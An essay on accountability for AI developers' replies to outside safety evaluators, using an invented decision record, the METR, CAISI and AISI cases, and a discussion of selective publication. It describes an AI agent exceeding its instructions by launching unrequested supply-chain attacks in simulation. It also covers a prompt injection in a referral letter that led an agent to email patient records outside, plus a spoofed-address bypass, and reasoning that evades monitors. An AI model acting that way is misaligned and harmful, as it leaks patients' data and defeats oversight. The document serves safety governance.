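Some reasons for rejecting advice are easy to check, such as that the developer's engineers failed to reproduce a reported attack or that a later snapshot already blocks it. Other reasons involve a judgement about how much risk other people should bear, and the person who makes that judgement should sign it.

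One common reason is that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic used this argument in June, when it showed that weaker models could write the exploit in Amazon's report. The argument can be correct, but if every developer relied on it, each could justify lowering its safeguards by pointing to the others. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax a safeguard after a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These are good conditions for any reply that uses this argument.

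The adviser should have one chance to respond to the developer's answer, since the developer may have misread the finding. A limit of, say, five working days for the developer and two for the adviser would stop the exchange from using up the time for repairs.

A company's lawyers may not like written answers, because if the model later causes harm, a claimant would first ask for any document in which an executive rejected a warning. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei arguing that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Under such a rule, the document could help a developer that had investigated the warning and had a decent reason for its decision, but it would hurt one that had ignored the warning. Written answers are partly meant to expose developers that ignore warnings.

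### A decision record on one page

The record below is invented. It follows the timetable for a launch on 1 June 2027, in which trusted partners get the model on 18 May.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Received 16 April. Instructions hidden in a referral letter made the agent email patient records to an outside address in 18 of 60 attempts. |
| Snapshot tested | Version of 1 April, hash beginning 9f3c. Email and records tools on, all safeguards on. |
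| Recommendation | Delay the launch by four weeks and retrain the model. |
| Reply | Sent 22 April. We reproduced the attack in 16 of 60 attempts and accept the finding. We reject the delay, because we can block this route without retraining. |
| Fix | Finished 10 May. The agent can't send a file to a new address until the user approves it. |
| Retest | 14 May, same evaluator, hash beginning b27e. The original attack failed in all 300 attempts. A new one, which imitates a hospital address, worked in 6 of 100. |
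| Decision | 17 May. Launch on schedule, but no email tool for any agent that can read patient records. |
| Decider | Dana Reyes, chief executive. The safety lead agreed. The board's committee read the evaluator's report on 15 May and did not delay the launch. |
| Publication | On 1 June: the finding, both sets of results, the reply and the decision. The wording of the attacks stays private until 1 September. |
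| Reopen if | The attack works in real use, or the agent gets another tool that can send files. |

A clean result is stronger evidence when it comes from more retests. If the repaired agent still failed 5% of the time, 60 attempts would have about a 1 in 20 chance of missing the problem (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). With 300 attempts, the chance of missing a 1% failure rate would be about the same. Even then, the result covers only the original attack. The evaluator found the second attack because it had time to look for a way around the repair.

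Reyes didn't follow the recommendation, but the finding changed the release twice. Readers would think the evaluator had failed if they saw only "recommendation rejected", or that the problem had gone away if they saw only "all 300 attacks blocked".

The last row is meant to prevent the decision from standing after the reasons for it no longer apply. OpenAI's governance framework has a similar provision, and the company also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Specific events are a better trigger than a six-month schedule, because a product that gets new tools every few weeks can change a lot in that time.

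A developer that receives 200 findings can't write a page on each. It could write one line on each minor fault and reserve the full record for findings about faults that could cause severe harm and findings that led an adviser to recommend a delay.

### Five dated facts for outsiders

Outsiders rarely see such a record. They can still judge a consultation if they can establish five facts, each with a date:

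1. When did the adviser's access begin?
2. Which snapshot did the adviser test?
3. What did the adviser find?
4. What did the developer answer?
5. What changed before release?

The dates can rule out some claims that make the consultation look more useful than it was. If a developer repaired a filter on 3 May and the evaluator reported the fault on 6 May, the report didn't cause the repair. If the evaluator tested a snapshot from March and the developer released a much-changed version in June, the finding may not apply to the released product. The fourth fact is needed to link the finding to the change, because a change can follow a finding for unrelated reasons.

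A consultation can go well without changing anything. An evaluator may test a model thoroughly, find nothing serious and tell the developer to go ahead, in which case the fifth answer would be "nothing". An outsider should worry when a developer leaves a serious finding unanswered, or claims outside approval but won't give the first two dates.

Five good answers show that the adviser had a real chance to affect the release and that the developer acted on what it heard. The developer may still not have needed the advice, since its own staff might have found the fault a day later.

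### Three cases

The best-known cases each fall short in a different place.

| Fact | CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | METR and Anthropic's pilot risk report | AISI and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access began | Before launch on 17 July 2025, exact date unclear | 20 August 2025 | Before rollout on 3 September 2026, exact date unclear |
| Snapshot | The released version | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both already released | A pre-release version with cyber filters off |
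| Finding | Two flaws, used in an attack that worked about half the time | 23 issues in an earlier draft of the review, 6 of them significant | Attacks that nobody asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs |
| Answer | OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day | Written and spoken replies, and a revised report | Unclear |
| Changed before release | Nothing shown | Nothing, as both models were already on sale | Unclear |

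CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is a strong example of an outside finding that led to a repair. OpenAI directly links the two, and it fixed the flaws quickly, within one business day. But customers were exposed until the fix. If CAISI's team had also attacked the system during its early access, OpenAI might have launched without the flaws.

METR's work is much better documented. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developer or users. METR received a draft on 20 August, reviewed the last version on 26 October and published two days later. In between, it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions and then requested more detail on five subjects.

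One of those requests led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then miss them.

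By the final version, METR's list had fallen from 23 issues to 12, of which 3 were significant. Some of the 12 were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of the original 23. METR still thought the models might carry out some simple harmful reasoning without writing it down, but it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the overall risk was very low.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's, which is reassuring but limited evidence. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a confidentiality agreement and changed nothing.

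METR's review could not affect the launch of Opus 4 or Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had already released in May and early August, but it could affect later models. METR recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning, and it considered Anthropic's suggested steps for future models promising. Anyone citing the review as pre-release consultation should name the later model it helped change.

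AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at the right time, but information about what happened afterwards is missing. AISI published results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the rollout. According to The Next Web, the model completed a supply-chain attack against targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people install. All the attacks took place in simulation.

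AISI may well have told OpenAI about this before the launch. OpenAI could also have had a good answer, since AISI had tested the model with cyber filters off and the public gets it with them on. But that answer would leave open whether the filters stop an agent that attacks on its own initiative as reliably as they stop a user who asks for an attack. Without a dated reply, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI considered this before 3 September.

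Anthropic's 2025 account of how government testers helped it improve its safeguards comes closer to showing what the advice changed. Adding the dates and snapshots would make that general claim specific enough for others to check.

### Two holds that the companies call their own

The biggest changes to release plans in late 2026 don't appear in the table, because the companies attributed them to their own work.

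On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers, and reports that the company had to weigh the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour.

AISI published its worrying results on GPT-6 Astra that same day. Their publication is unlikely to have stopped OpenAI's launch, though both cases involved models that exceeded their instructions. AISI had tested a different model, and OpenAI could hardly have tested, debated and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the hours after AISI published. AISI might have warned OpenAI privately weeks earlier, which might have led OpenAI's researchers to look harder at the next model, but no public document establishes that this happened.

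Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is harder to interpret because it covered several decisions that news reports sometimes merged. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release. The Associated Press story in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. CNN's report, carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, distinguishes this training delay from a pause in general releases, and the passages that Johnson quotes from Amodei's essay support that distinction.

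| Decision | Reason Amodei gave | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | When the filters improve |
| Limit employees' use of one frontier model | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening its monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Delay training the next model | Time to improve security and alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

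The release pause is the decision most relevant to consultation. Amodei wrote of the filters that "we found they were not yet at the standard" more capable models require. He didn't name the models or say when the tests took place, so the second fact is missing and the third has no date. Readers can't tell whether "we" includes outside testers whose attacks got through.

Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the training delay, and he did not attribute it to an estimate METR had made a few weeks earlier. After interviewing staff and reading internal data, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with help from AI. The estimate may still have influenced the delay, since such a finding from an evaluator could be a sensible reason to slow down.

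Other factors might have affected the timing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes criticism from former employees, a protest by more than 100 people on the day the shares began trading, and a statement from a coalition of critics that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. She also mentions rumours that weekend of a breakthrough against encryption, which Anthropic had not confirmed and some experts doubted. Because public pressure isn't consultation, it would be a mistake to credit an evaluator with a change that protesters brought about.

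The delay was probably more than a gesture. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. This is good evidence that the company took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show who pointed the problem out.

A company also benefits from calling such a decision its own. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This may spread good habits across the industry, and it means a delay can help Anthropic recruit if it looks like a choice. Investors did not seem to mind either, as the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. In thezvi's view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its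 own disadvantage and sometimes acts because it is forced to, in ways that aren't obvious.

If a company announces a hold and credits nobody else, the announcement is weak evidence about whether outside advice contributed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it did. If it did, the company would still present the decision as its own 90% of the time. If it didn't, the company would always do so. After reading the announcement, an outsider should lower the chance of outside influence only from 50% to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). The announcement alone therefore doesn't justify giving the credit to either the company or its advisers.

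OpenAI's pause in August is a useful contrast because the company did name an outside event. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments that had underscored the growing risks, the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI said its new measures were not solely a response to the break-in. Even so, the public can connect an outsider's discovery to a change in OpenAI's plans, though the outsider was a victim whom nobody had consulted.

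### How selective publication distorts the picture

The published cases are a poor sample of all consultations because the people who decide what to publish have an interest in how the consultations look. Suppose developers consult outsiders 100 times and change the release in 20 cases. If they publish half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80, readers see 10 cases with a change and 8 without. Consultation then appears to change the release 56% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

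Secrecy can also lower the figure. The findings that change a release most may be the ones developers can't publish, because they would help an attacker or reveal an intelligence source. If developers published only 2 of the 20 changes and 40 of the other 80 cases, consultation would appear to change the release about 5% of the time instead of 20%.

Both distortions probably occur. A developer has good reason to publicize a flaw it fixed in one business day. But if a government tester privately persuades a developer to drop a feature, the public may never find out, and a model that a company abandons after a warning may never have a system card. The strongest effects of advice could therefore be the hardest to find, as could the worst failures if an evaluator's contract lets the developer block publication.

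Outsiders need to know how many consultations took place, including any that were never described publicly. Medical researchers had a similar problem with drug trials that companies ran but never reported, and many journals now publish a trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling patients. A developer could likewise announce each consultation when access begins, naming the adviser and the general subject. If it announced 12 consultations in a year and published results from 3, outsiders would know that results from the other 9 were missing.

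When an evaluator's findings can't be made public, it could still publish the report's hash on the day it delivers the report. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but if the report comes out two years later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the evaluator wrote those exact words before the launch. The developer could do the same with its reply. This takes almost no effort or money and would settle many arguments about who knew what and when, though it can't show that either document is accurate.

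A public body could check the confidential parts, in the spirit of SB 53, although Ziosi reports that California still needs to strengthen the system of evaluators this would require. An official with access to every decision record could publish totals, such as how many serious findings the developer received, how many it answered before launch and how many led to a change.

Companies might write one set of records for the official and keep another for themselves. thezvi complains that Anthropic already has a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and expects companies to game such reports if they want to. Decision records are harder to fake if the adviser keeps a signed copy of the finding and the reply. An official who doubted the company's version could then compare it with the adviser's copy.
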